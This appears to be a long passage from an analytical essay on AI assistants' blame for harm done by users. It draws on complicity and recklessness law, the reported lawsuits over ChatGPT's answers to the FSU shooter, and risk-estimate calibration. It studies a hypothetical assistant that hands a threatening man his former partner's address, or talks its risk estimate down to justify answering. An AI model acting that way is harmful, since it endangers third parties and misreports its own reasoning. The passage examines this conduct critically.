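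The BGH therefore restricted the rule for everyday professional help. Its leading judgment, from 2000, concerned bank staff who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously, which made tax evasion easier. If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the professional knows it, the help loses its everyday character and counts as aiding. If the professional merely thinks the customer might use the help for a crime, he is normally not guilty. He is guilty, however, if the risk he recognised was so high, and the customer so visibly inclined to offend, that by helping he made the offender's cause his own concern.

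If looking up an address counts as everyday professional help, the assistant would probably benefit from this restriction even if it had resigned itself to the harm. A 20% risk is hard to call very high, and the man's remark that she "will pay" is a doubtful sign that he is inclined to violence. The result would probably change if he had written that she would be sorry she ever hid from him and the assistant had put the risk at 80%.

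Everyday acts are hard to identify. Selling a hammer is normal business for a hardware shop, but not when the buyer has just run in from a street fight and is shouting threats at someone outside. The BGH accepted that no kind of act is harmless in all circumstances, so its rule depends on what the helper knew. The rule protects ordinary business, which would be hard to carry on if people had to refuse customers on every suspicion. A taxi driver who is indifferent to the passenger's plans gets the same protection as one who hopes the passenger will abandon them.

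### Whether to punish reckless helpers

In the running case, the assistant consciously took a serious risk with the woman's safety, but the rules on complicity would usually not cover it, because it neither intended to help an assault nor knew that one would follow. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Kadish asks whether the law should close this gap.

His argument starts from how the law treats people who do harm directly. A man who fires at a tin can in a crowded park, knowing he may hit someone, can be guilty of manslaughter if he kills a passer-by. Suppose instead that he lends the loaded gun to a friend who is raging about a neighbour, knowing there is a real chance the friend will use it, and the friend shoots the neighbour dead. He may escape liability for the killing because he didn't intend to help with it. In both cases he knowingly risked another person's life without a good reason.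 If recklessness is enough to make him guilty when he fires the gun himself, we need an explanation of why it isn't enough when he lends the gun to someone who may fire it.

Under section 2.06(4) of the Model Penal Code, a person who deliberately promotes someone else's dangerous conduct can already be guilty of a crime defined by its result if he was reckless about that result. For example, a passenger who urges a driver to race through a town can be guilty if the driver kills a pedestrian, because the passenger wants the racing and is reckless about the death. This provision would not cover the assistant, because the dangerous conduct would be the assault, which the assistant does not want to promote.

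One objection to going further is that almost anything can help a criminal. Landlords, locksmiths, car-hire firms and relatives all assist people who might misuse what they get. Kadish's side can answer that recklessness covers only substantial and unjustifiable risks, so a locksmith doing an ordinary job for an ordinary customer would not be liable. But a jury would judge the risk after a burglary, when the warning signs look clearer than they did to the locksmith beforehand. To be safe, he might turn away people who merely look suspicious, and many of them would be innocent.

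Another objection is that an accomplice is normally guilty of the same offence as the person he helped, so a reckless helper could be guilty of murder although he wanted nobody to die. That is a good reason to convict him of something less serious. New York's offence of criminal facilitation applies to someone who believes it "probable" that he is aiding a person who intends to commit a crime, if his help does contribute to a felony. The assistant thinks violence improbable, so even this lesser offence would not cover its help.

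Some people would also object that responsibility for a crime belongs to the person who chooses to commit it, and that a supplier has no duty to police his customers. This objection is more persuasive against treating the supplier as a murderer than against saying that he did something wrong. If the man attacks his former partner, he is fully to blame for the attack. The assistant can still be to blame for giving him the address, because one person can be fully to blame without excusing another.

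The objections about juries and nervous locksmiths are about the effects of a criminal law. They are reasons to leave some reckless helpers unpunished, but they do little to show how much blame a particular helper deserves. An assistant that answers many people shares the locksmith's problem to some extent. If it treated every expression of anger as a threat, it would refuse many people who only wanted to post a letter. The harm of refusing them bears on whether answering was justified, and it is the same whatever the assistant hoped.

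### More than indifference

The US Supreme Court has moved further away from punishing reckless help. Its two recent decisions concerned civil suits against companies but relied on principles from criminal law.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group's supporters used their platforms, but that the companies did too little to remove them. The court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It described the companies' relationship with the group, like their relationship with other users, as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

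Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were illegally selling guns to traffickers for drug cartels. The court held that the complaint did not plausibly show that the manufacturers aided those sales. They might have been indifferent to what some dealers did with their guns, but an aider has to take part in the crime as something he wants to bring about.

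A supplier who hopes that no crime will follow doesn't want a crime any more than a supplier who doesn't care. But these decisions already protect the indifferent supplier, so hoping gives a supplier no extra protection.

It is less certain how far they would protect an assistant. Twitter's systems carried posts written by the group's supporters and treated them much like anyone else's. An assistant, by contrast, writes its own answer to one person's question after reading what he has said about why he wants to know. The court in *Taamneh* recognised that a provider might be liable if it supplied routine services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods. A court could see an answer fitted to a man's apparent plan as closer to that exception than to hosting his posts, but the man in the running case asked only for an address, which is an ordinary thing to look up.

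### The Florida State University shooting

The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six, may show how American courts apply these principles to a chatbot. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, as reported in CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role*. His trial is now due to begin on 8 June 2027, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

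#### What the chat logs show

Legal Newsline (2026) quotes from the logs of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. On the day of the shooting, he asked what happened to mass shooters and whether Florida had a maximum-security prison. The logs also include his questions about how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it took to get into the media. ChatGPT said there was no official threshold but gave a rough number. When he asked about that number of victims at his own university, it said such a shooting would almost certainly receive national coverage. He asked about shotgun ammunition and uploaded a photograph of some shells, and when he asked whether they were lethal at close range, ChatGPT said they were.

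CBS News reported that he also asked when the student union was busiest. Records show he was still consulting ChatGPT in a campus car park just before the attack, according to WLRN's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026).

In the quoted exchanges, he never says that he plans to shoot anyone. A student writing about the media could have asked several of these questions, and a hunter could have asked about the shells. Together the questions are much more alarming, because they concern a particular place, the number of victims, the ammunition and the busiest time. But ChatGPT's quoted answers don't predict that he would act or express hope that he wouldn't. They also don't show whether anything in the system corresponded to awareness of a risk.

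#### The criminal inquiry

Attorney General Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026 and said that ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice", including on what type of gun to use, according to CBS News. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. It also said it had identified an account believed to be Ikner's and shared it with law enforcement.

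Legal Newsline explains that Florida treats someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. This is presumably why Uthmeier said that a person in ChatGPT's place would face murder charges. But Florida's standard jury instruction on principals also requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. If a clerk had given the same answers, prosecutors would have to prove that she meant to help a killing, and the quoted answers alone seem insufficient to prove that. If she had noticed the danger and kept answering, she might well have been reckless.

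The subpoenas cover OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules for reporting possible crimes to the police, and a chart of its senior managers. These documents could show what OpenAI's staff knew about such conversations and how they had decided to handle them.

The law that Uthmeier proposed in September 2026 would apply to corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal would be easier to explain if Uthmeier doubted that existing law reaches OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that existing law is too narrow to do so.

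#### The civil suits

The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. They allege that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it helped him plan the shooting and "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. Their claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn, according to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026). Reese Gourley, a student who survived being shot, later sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies for punitive damages and compensation for his injuries, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

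Uthmeier filed Florida's own civil case on 1 June 2026. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that in September he made another filing in the case, seeking to stop OpenAI's development work.

The Chabba family's complaint alleges that the conversations "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning imminent harm. It adds that ChatGPT either failed to put the signs together or was never designed to recognise such a threat. If we judge ChatGPT as we would a person in its place, this is an accusation of negligence, like accusing a clerk of missing a danger that a reasonable person would have seen, rather than of seeing it and hoping no harm would follow. Some of the families' claims require proof only of negligence, which would be easier to prove than awareness.

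In September 2026, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

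The argument that OpenAI could not have known concerns foresight, and it is stronger for any one of the questions than for all of them together. It is also ambiguous about whether OpenAI's employees or its system could have known. Perhaps no employee read the messages before the attack, but the families say that the system should have recognised the threat. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, Rinkerman, a practising lawyer, lists among the core issues whether a company has a duty to identify users who are likely to misuse its chatbot. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports a related dispute in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, in which OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's threats.

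The argument about third-party crime assumes that the gunman's free act breaks the causal link between OpenAI and the deaths. *Kennedy* shows how strong that idea can be in criminal law. In a civil case, the families could reply with section 449 of the *Restatement*. Under that rule, if ChatGPT's design was careless because it left dangerous users free to plan attacks, an attack by such a user would not prevent OpenAI from being liable. That reply works only if the court first accepts that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care.

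OpenAI's argument that the information was public is stronger for some answers than for others. The effect of a shotgun shell at close range is widely known, so telling Ikner about it may have added little to the danger. But a person can be an accomplice even if the offender could have got the same help elsewhere. The Chabba family also allege encouragement, and no public source would have encouraged him in a conversation about his own thoughts.

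The families and survivors have since amended some of their suits. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 OpenAI was again asking the federal court to dismiss them, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims. At that point the claims against the company were still allegations, which it denied, and Ikner had not yet stood trial.

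### Trusting the user to choose well

A defender of the assistant could accept all of this law and still say that it leaves out a moral difference between the man and the boiler. We estimate a boiler's chance of bursting and act accordingly. Treating a man the same way, as a hazard with a 20% failure rate, can seem disrespectful, because he hasn't done anything yet and may still be weighing what to do. He might resent learning that the assistant had made the decision for him because of a few angry words.

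In *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that trusting someone can be reasonable even when the evidence does not show that he is trustworthy, because the trust may help to make him so. It expresses hope in what he could do, and he may come to see himself as capable of it and try to live up to that hope. Parents may do this when they leave a careless teenager in charge of the house for a weekend. Their trust gives her a reason to become more careful, even if they aren't confident that nothing will get broken.

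This distinguishes a person from a boiler, which holds or bursts regardless of what anybody hopes. It also explains why hoping that someone will refrain need not be passive. But trust can affect a person in this way only if he knows about it. In the running case, the assistant gives the man an address and keeps its hope to itself. He never learns that it trusts him, so its hope cannot affect him.

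Suppose the assistant did tell him, "I'm giving you this because I believe you'll sort things out with her calmly." Some people would respond well to that, and others would ignore it. If the assistant had grounds for thinking he would respond well, it should lower its estimate of the danger. It should still be judged by the risk it thinks remains, just as Shimmen should be judged by the risk he saw in the kick he aimed.

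The more serious difficulty is that somebody else bears the risk. If a woman lends her savings to a brother who has gambled away money before, the money she risks is her own, and we can admire her generosity even if we think her unwise. An assistant that trusts the man with the address risks his former partner's safety. She hasn't agreed to this, and she may have moved so that her safety would not depend on his self-control. The parents, too, would be in a different position if the house they left to their daughter belonged to a neighbour.

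Licensing a new driver is easier to justify than giving the man his former partner's address, though a defender could cite it as one of the many ways we expose third parties to other people's choices without asking them. The examiner has tested the driver, each driver poses a small risk, and pedestrians benefit from living in a place where people can drive. The former partner gains nothing from the man's having her address, and a one-in-five chance of violence is far above the risk we accept from a licensed driver.

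Respect for the man is still a reason for the assistant to do more than flatly refuse him. If he means well, a letter through a solicitor gives him most of what he needs without anyone calling him a criminal. He can still choose how to behave, and if he chooses badly, he will not have her address from the assistant.

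## How the probability that a user will act bears on blame

Withholding the address protects the former partner only if giving it would have put her in more danger. The added danger depends partly on how likely the man is to act, which the assistant estimates at 20%, and partly on whether he could have found her without help and how badly he would hurt her.

### The risk that an answer adds

We can write the risk that the assistant imposes by answering as a product of three quantities:

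risk imposed = p × q × L

Here p is the probability that the user will follow through, given everything he has said. q is the probability that, if he does attack her, he would not have done so without the address. L is the severity of the harm. As long as answering never prevents an attack, the answer raises her chance of being attacked by p × q.

Suppose a serious assault counts as 100 units of harm, and the man would have had a 50% chance of getting the address from friends if the assistant had refused. The assistant's answer then imposes a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 units. The units are arbitrary, but they let us compare one answer with another.

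The technical meanings of "risk" that Hansson lists in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* include the probability of an unwanted event, here 20%, and the statistical expectation value of such events, here 10 units. The expectation value is the average harm that answers like this one would add if the assistant gave a great many of them.

Hope is not a factor in the product. An assistant that wanted the woman hurt and one that dreaded it would both arrive at 10 units if they made the same estimates. The hope that he won't act can change the result only by distorting p. If the assistant lowers its estimate from 20% to 2% because it wants him to be harmless, the product falls from 10 to 1, although the man has told it nothing new and the woman is in as much danger as before. An error of that size can easily reverse a decision. If the assistant thinks the address is worth 3 units to him, it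 will refuse at 20% and answer at 2%.

The wish to be useful can distort q in a similar way, because an assistant may conclude too readily that the man would have found her anyway. As q approaches zero, so does the whole product, however dangerous he is. Sometimes he would have found her anyway, such as when her address is in the phone directory. But this is a poor excuse when several parties could each refuse. Suppose three agencies hold her address and each is sure the other two would hand it over. Each can then say that its own answer adds almost nothing, and the man gets the address from whichever he asks first. The law of complicity does not allow this excuse, since a helper can be guilty even if his help made no difference.

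### Gambling with somebody else's safety

An expectation value is an average, and people often care about more than the average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on how AI systems should handle risk, compares two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but nearly everyone would treat them differently, because losing the second could ruin a person. Similarly, if a death counts as 10,000 units, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death comes to 10 units, the same as the assistant's answer in the running case. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome would consider the chance of a death more serious.

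This gives a defender another way to appeal to hope. He could say that the assistant kept its estimate at 20% but gave more weight to the outcome it hoped for, which need not involve any mistake about the odds. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners choosing between a 50% chance of a table at an exciting new restaurant and a certain table at a mediocre one. The diners agree on the odds and differ only in their attitude to risk, yet one takes the chance and the other doesn't.

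Unlike the diners, who are risking their own evenings, the assistant is risking the woman's safety. A greater willingness to risk someone else's safety is no defence to recklessness, because it is close to what recklessness means.

The assistant can't excuse itself by adopting the man's attitude to risk either. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between AI systems that act as proxies, copying their users' attitudes to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, for which developers set or tightly limit those attitudes. They focus mainly on systems that take complex actions with little supervision, and note that a chatbot affects society mostly through the people who use it. But either kind of assistant, if it copied a user who was relaxed about endangering his former partner, would be relaxed about it too.

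### How likely "substantial" is

Criminal law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial risk. *People v. Hall* (2000), a Colorado Supreme Court case about a skier, shows how low the chance of harm can be and still count as substantial.

Nathan Hall worked as a lift operator on Vail mountain and had been a ski racer at school. On the last day of the season in April 1997, he finished his shift and skied down fast, leaning back with his arms out and bouncing from one bump to the next. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit and killed Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter.

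The county court dismissed the charge before trial and a district court agreed, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". Skiing too fast for the conditions does not usually kill anyone, so by that test Hall had not been reckless.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the test. It said a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", provided the harm is grave enough. Its example is someone who puts a single bullet in a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk is substantial even though the chance of death is at most one in six. But a fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

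The probability needed therefore falls as the harm becomes more serious. The assistant's 20% is slightly above the odds with the revolver, although it is a chance of injury and not necessarily of death. A far smaller probability could be enough for something much worse, such as help with poisoning a water supply, while 20% might not be enough for a minor prank. The court left the question to be answered on the facts of each case and did not suggest that a jury should multiply the probability by the gravity of the harm.

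The court did require those facts to be described in enough detail to show the risk. Driving a truck with failing brakes on a highway, for example, is much riskier than "driving a truck" suggests. The court also cited a Connecticut case about a man who had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit, where "installing a heater" would have left out what made the job dangerous. The lower courts had made this mistake when they described Hall as skiing too fast. A detective testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain in eleven years, but most people who skied there presumably had more control than Hall did.

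The corresponding mistake in the running case is to say that the assistant merely looked up an address, which makes p seem tiny because hardly any requests for an address end in violence. The assistant gave the address to a man who had just said that his former partner would pay, so p is the probability that he will act, given that remark.

*Hall* is a limited precedent. The court decided only that Hall had to stand trial. A jury later convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced him to 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. That offence requires only negligence, so the case helps show how large a risk must be but does not establish that Hall knew the size of the risk he took.

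### What the answer is good for

The Colorado Supreme Court also uses the Model Penal Code drafters' example of a surgeon, and gives his operation a 75% chance of killing the patient. A good enough purpose can therefore justify a much higher risk than the assistant's. To decide whether the assistant's risk was "unjustifiable", a court weighs the benefits of answering against the product of p, q and L.

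*Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* (Simons, 2002) describes this weighing as a sliding scale. A trivial risk of a trivial harm needs only a slight justification, and the justification must be stronger when the harm is more probable or more severe. The paper is describing ordinary negligence in civil law, but the comparison in *Hall* works in much the same way.

The relevant benefit is what the answer adds beyond the best safer alternative. Suppose the address is worth 3 units to a man with an honest purpose, and a letter through a solicitor would give him 2. Giving him the address then adds only 1 unit, and only if his purpose is honest. That is far too little to justify a risk of 10, but it would roughly balance the risk of 1 that the assistant calculates when it lowers its estimate to 2%. A little wishful thinking can therefore make a plainly bad decision look like a close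 one. Urgency doesn't always change the comparison. If the couple's child were in hospital, the man would have an excellent reason to reach her, but a nurse could phone her without telling him where she lives.

Simons leaves open whether "substantial" is a separate requirement or one aspect of "unjustifiable", whereas the court in *Hall* analyses the two separately. The difference matters when the risk is tiny and there is no reason for taking it. If an assistant gave out a stranger's address for fun, with a one-in-a-million chance of violence, it would have no justification, but whether it had been reckless would depend on whether a risk that small could ever count as substantial.

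The product also rises smoothly with p, but the Model Penal Code's levels of fault change in steps. An assistant that answers when the user is 20% likely to act and one that answers when the user is 70% likely to act are both reckless, and the label changes only when the harm becomes practically certain. Moral blame need not follow those steps. The assistant that answers at 70% deserves more blame because it exposes the woman to three and a half times the danger for the same trivial reason. A judge could take a similar difference into account when sentencing.

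### The agent's estimate or the evidence

People looking at the same message can disagree about p, the probability that the user will act. Alexander and Ferzan, who grade blame by what the agent believed and why it acted, use the agent's own estimate. They argue that risk always depends on somebody's information. An observer who knew everything would put the probability of an attack at 1 or 0, so any figure in between reflects ignorance. They judge the agent by the information it has because it can act only on that.

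On a rival view, blame depends on the probability that the agent's evidence supports rather than on the agent's own estimate. The two views differ only when that estimate doesn't fit the evidence.

| | The evidence supports 20% | The evidence supports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant estimates 20% and answers without good reason** | Both views blame it for taking a serious risk. | The own-estimate view blames it equally. The evidence view finds no serious risk. |
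| **The assistant estimates 0.1% and answers for an ordinary reason** | The own-estimate view does not blame it for answering. The evidence view does. | Neither view blames it. |

Suppose a woman asks for her sister's address so that she can send a birthday card. The assistant is oddly pessimistic about families and puts the chance of violence at 20%, but gives her the address anyway. Nothing in her message supports that estimate, and her sister is in no unusual danger. Still, the assistant believed it was gambling with someone's safety for the sake of a card. The own-estimate view seems right here, because an assistant willing to do this would presumably do the same when the danger was real.

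The evidence view is more persuasive in the opposite case, where the assistant reads "will pay" and has strong reason to worry, but puts the chance that the user will act at 0.1%. If only its own estimate mattered, an agent could reduce its blame by being bad at estimating. Alexander and Ferzan would accept that result, since they don't regard negligence as culpable. On their view, a careless assistant would escape blame even though asking the user what he meant might have revealed the danger.

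The shaded estimate of 2% falls between these cases. Simons thinks we could plausibly call a person reckless if she is aware of a very slight risk and should have inferred that it was substantial. But he thinks the Model Penal Code would apparently treat her as merely negligent, since she was not aware of a substantial risk. After *Hall*, an assistant that had talked itself down to 2% can't assume that this risk is slight, so it can't count on being treated as merely negligent. A 2% chance of a serious assault, taken for a trivial reason, may well be substantial, and then the assistant is reckless even by its own estimate.

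Courts also use the evidence to work out what the defendant really thought. In *Hall*, the judges said that a jury may infer that a defendant was aware of a risk from what a reasonable person with his training would have understood, but must not convict him of recklessness if he was in fact unaware. When an assistant has stated its estimate, this inference is less necessary, and the evidence is mainly useful for testing whether the estimate was any good.

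It can be hard to say what probability the evidence supports, however. The man belongs to the group of people who ask for somebody's address, very few of whom hurt anyone. He also belongs to the groups of separated men who say they are owed money and of men who speak angrily about a former partner who has moved without telling them. The estimate of p depends on which group is used. The narrowest group describes him best, but there is the least information about it. Reasonable people could settle on 10% or 30%, but it would be unreasonable to choose the broadest group because it gives the most convenient answer. Clifford's shipowner did roughly that when he thought about how many voyages his ship had survived and ignored her condition.

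When judging moral blame, we can use the assistant's own estimate of how likely the user is to act to decide whether it knowingly took a risk, and use the evidence to decide whether a low estimate should count in its favor.

### Ten thousand requests

A language model may receive thousands of similar requests and will tend to answer them in similar ways, so deciding how to treat one is close to deciding how to treat them all.

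If 10,000 users ask for a former partner's address, and the average probability that a user will go on to hurt someone is 0.1%, the expected number who will do so is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. If they act independently, the chance that none of them will is at most 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is less than one in 20,000. An assistant that answers every request therefore cannot sensibly hope that all the users will behave, even though it can hope so for each one.

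The risk can vary widely between requests. Suppose that 25 of the 10,000 requests resemble the running case and have a 20% chance of leading to violence, while the other 9,975 each have a chance of about 0.05%. Each group then accounts for about five of the ten expected attacks. An assistant that withheld the address in only those 25 cases would inconvenience one user in 400 and, if none of the 25 could find the address elsewhere, would prevent about half of the harm. Twenty of the 25 would not have attacked anyone, but a letter through a solicitor would still serve any honest purpose they had. An assistant that considered only the average would either give the address to the 25 or refuse the other 9,975 users as well.

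Someone who decides that the assistant should answer all 10,000 requests is practically certain that somebody will get hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, that looks like knowledge, not just recklessness. But the risk from each request is 0.1%, which may not even be substantial, and it would be surprising if the harm counted as knowing merely because the assistant took that risk often enough.

Hospitals, airlines and car manufacturers can predict that their work will eventually kill people they cannot yet name. Lawyers call this statistical knowledge. A surgical department that performs 10,000 operations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, can expect ten deaths, but hardly anyone thinks its surgeons knowingly kill ten patients in the sense a poisoner does. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons argues that statistical knowledge ordinarily involves less blame than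 knowing that one's act will harm a particular person, though he finds the difference surprisingly hard to explain.

The victims' anonymity can't be the whole explanation. A man who poisons one tin of soup and puts it among 10,000 on a supermarket's shelves doesn't know who will eat it. Each customer faces a tiny risk, but the man knows that someone will probably die, and we would judge him as we judge any other poisoner. However, he imposes all these risks in a single act, and his purpose could not justify even one of them.

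The third *Restatement* deals with the problem by restricting its rule that a person intends a harm if he is substantially certain of it. The rule applies only when he knows he will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. That includes the smelter's neighbours but not the former partners of 10,000 users, who live all over the world. Without a restriction like this, the level of fault would depend on how many acts we chose to count together. For example, a careful driver takes a very small risk on each journey, but a bus company with enough careful drivers is certain to injure someone eventually.

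When the risks of many answers are added up, the benefits must be added up too. If each answer does more good than expected harm, 10,000 of them do as well, and the certainty that someone will be hurt does not by itself make a justified practice wrong. But the net harm of answers that do more harm than good grows in proportion to their number. Whoever adopts the practice of giving them 10,000 times deserves much more blame than a clerk who makes one such mistake, even if we still call the fault recklessness.

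Counting the answers together does make an important difference if "substantial" is a separate requirement. If that requirement applied to each answer separately, an assistant could be excused for giving 10,000 answers, each with a 0.1% risk that seemed too small to matter, even though ten women were hurt for no good reason. The sensible course for a system that answers on this scale is to ask whether the practice as a whole imposes a substantial risk, and then whether the benefits of answering this kind of request justify it. The assistant still needs to estimate the risk in each conversation to find the 25 dangerous requests among the 10,000.

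### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, instructs a model that cannot verify who is writing to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and to consider which response would be best across all of them. Under this guidance, some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. The model can answer other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result or the benefits are large.

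This is the policy view, and it implies the same sliding scale as *Hall*, in which the tolerable probability falls as the harm gets worse. The constitution also lists considerations for the model to weigh, including how probable the harm is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe it would be, and how much the model's help adds to what people can freely find. These correspond closely to p, L and q. Signs of bad intent in the conversation also count, so the model is not supposed to treat a man who has made a threat as an average member of the public.

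The document deliberately gives no formula for combining these considerations and no threshold for ordinary requests. Anthropic has explained that its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that it now thinks models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them to judge new situations well. The Decoder reports that rigid rules remain only for "hard constraints". Giving out an address is not one of them. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describes the text as mostly broad standards instead of clear-cut rules.

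"Substantial", "unjustifiable" and "gross deviation" are broad standards too. Simons notes that one function of a standard such as negligence is to let the judge or jury give it content. Anthropic leaves that to the model. Unlike a jury, which decides after the event and has no stake in the result, the model decides beforehand and has been trained to be helpful. It also has to choose which people to imagine, and this choice can determine its response. It will probably answer if it imagines everyone who wants a former partner's address, but if it imagines only those who have also just said that she "will pay", it will probably ask a question or suggest a solicitor.

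Considering the whole range of senders also lets the assistant refuse without accusing anyone. It can accept that this man is probably harmless and still withhold the address, because it must treat everyone who writes the same words the same way. A bank does something similar when it asks every customer for identification, including those the cashier recognises.

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024 to describe how the company wants its models to behave, started differently, with a default of assuming the best intentions of the user. In one example, the assistant declines to explain how to shoplift but lists common shoplifting methods for a person who says he runs a small shop and wants to watch out for them. A thief could get the same list by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI considered this misuse by the human, not misbehaviour by the AI. The company has revised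 the document several times since.

A presumption of good intentions sets the starting value of p, but the assistant must still judge how much a particular remark should raise it. The presumption works well for the shopkeeper's question because the possible loss is small and a thief would learn little he couldn't find elsewhere. If the person asking has lied, he has given the assistant a false reason to trust him, and it makes sense to blame him for that. The man in the running case has not deceived anybody. He said something alarming and gave no reassuring explanation, so an assistant that presumed he meant well would be relying on its own assumption rather than on anything he told it.

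### When a low estimate reduces blame

Unlike a hope, a low estimate of the probability that a user will act is a claim about how much danger somebody is in, and it can be well or badly made. It should reduce blame only if it was well made and guided the assistant's decision.

An estimate of the probability that the user will act counts in the assistant's favor only if the assistant makes it before deciding whether to answer. If the assistant drafts a reply containing the address, adds a private note that the risk is "about 2%" and then sends the reply, the estimate did not affect the choice, so the assistant deserves no credit for it. The order of sentences in a reasoning trace is some evidence of when the assistant made its estimate, although a model may already be inclined to answer before it writes anything.

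The estimate also has to respond to what the man says. It should rise if he adds that she'll be sorry she ever hid from him, and fall if he explains that his brother will collect the keys from her on Saturday. If it stays at 0.1% after both messages, the assistant isn't estimating what this man will do. An assistant that never asks what he means by "will pay" may also be avoiding evidence that would raise its estimate.

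Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur, can only be judged over many estimates. No one can tell from one conversation whether an assistant was right to estimate a 2% chance that the user would act. If it estimates 2% for each of 1,000 users and about 20 of them act, it is calibrated at that level, but if 200 act, it has been far too optimistic. Assistants rarely learn what their users go on to do, so someone else usually has to collect the results. An assistant that has no such record, or knows that it tends to underestimate danger, should rely less on its low estimates.

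Calibration can't replace attention to warning signs. In the example of the 10,000 requests, an assistant that gave every user a 0.1% probability of acting would be perfectly calibrated, because ten in 10,000 would act, but it would have missed the 25 users who accounted for half of the danger.

Finally, the assistant has to act on the estimate consistently. Suppose the man had asked for the home address of an engineer at the company that developed the assistant, using the same words about making her pay, and the assistant had refused because he sounded dangerous. It could not then use a low estimate to justify giving him his former partner's address. Either it did not believe the estimate, or it cared less about his former partner's safety than about the engineer's. It would raise the same suspicion if it added a disclaimer to protect the company while telling itself that there was nothing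 to worry about.

If the assistant produced a low estimate only afterwards, or did not believe it, we should judge the assistant by the higher estimate it believed at the time.

An estimate that passes all four tests can remove blame when there is a decent reason for answering. Suppose the man writes politely that he and his former partner have agreed to exchange their children's winter clothes by post, and that he has lost the text with her new address. The assistant asks a question or two, puts the chance of violence at 0.1%, and gives him the address. Its estimates at that level have been accurate in the past, and it would have done the same with anyone else's address. If he then attacks her, the assistant was wrong about him but not reckless or negligent, whether or not it had hoped he would do no harm.

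## How far estimates of user follow-through can be trusted

The assistant in the running case puts the chance of violence at 20%, and much of the argument about its blame depends on that figure. It could have said 5% or 40% with equal confidence. Such an estimate deserves trust only if similar estimates have proved accurate, and an assistant has very little way of checking that.

### Scoring a forecaster

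The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate a set of forecasts is. For each forecast, we take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. We square the differences and average them. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose that 100 users threaten someone and 10 of them act. A forecaster who says 2% for every user scores

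(10 × 0.98² + 90 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.0964

and one who says 10% for every user scores

(10 × 0.90² + 90 × 0.10²) / 100 = 0.0900.

The second forecaster is calibrated and has the better score, but the gap looks trivially small even though the first underestimated the danger by a factor of five. Such small gaps are common with rare events. Even a forecaster who predicts that nobody will ever act scores only 0.1000 here.

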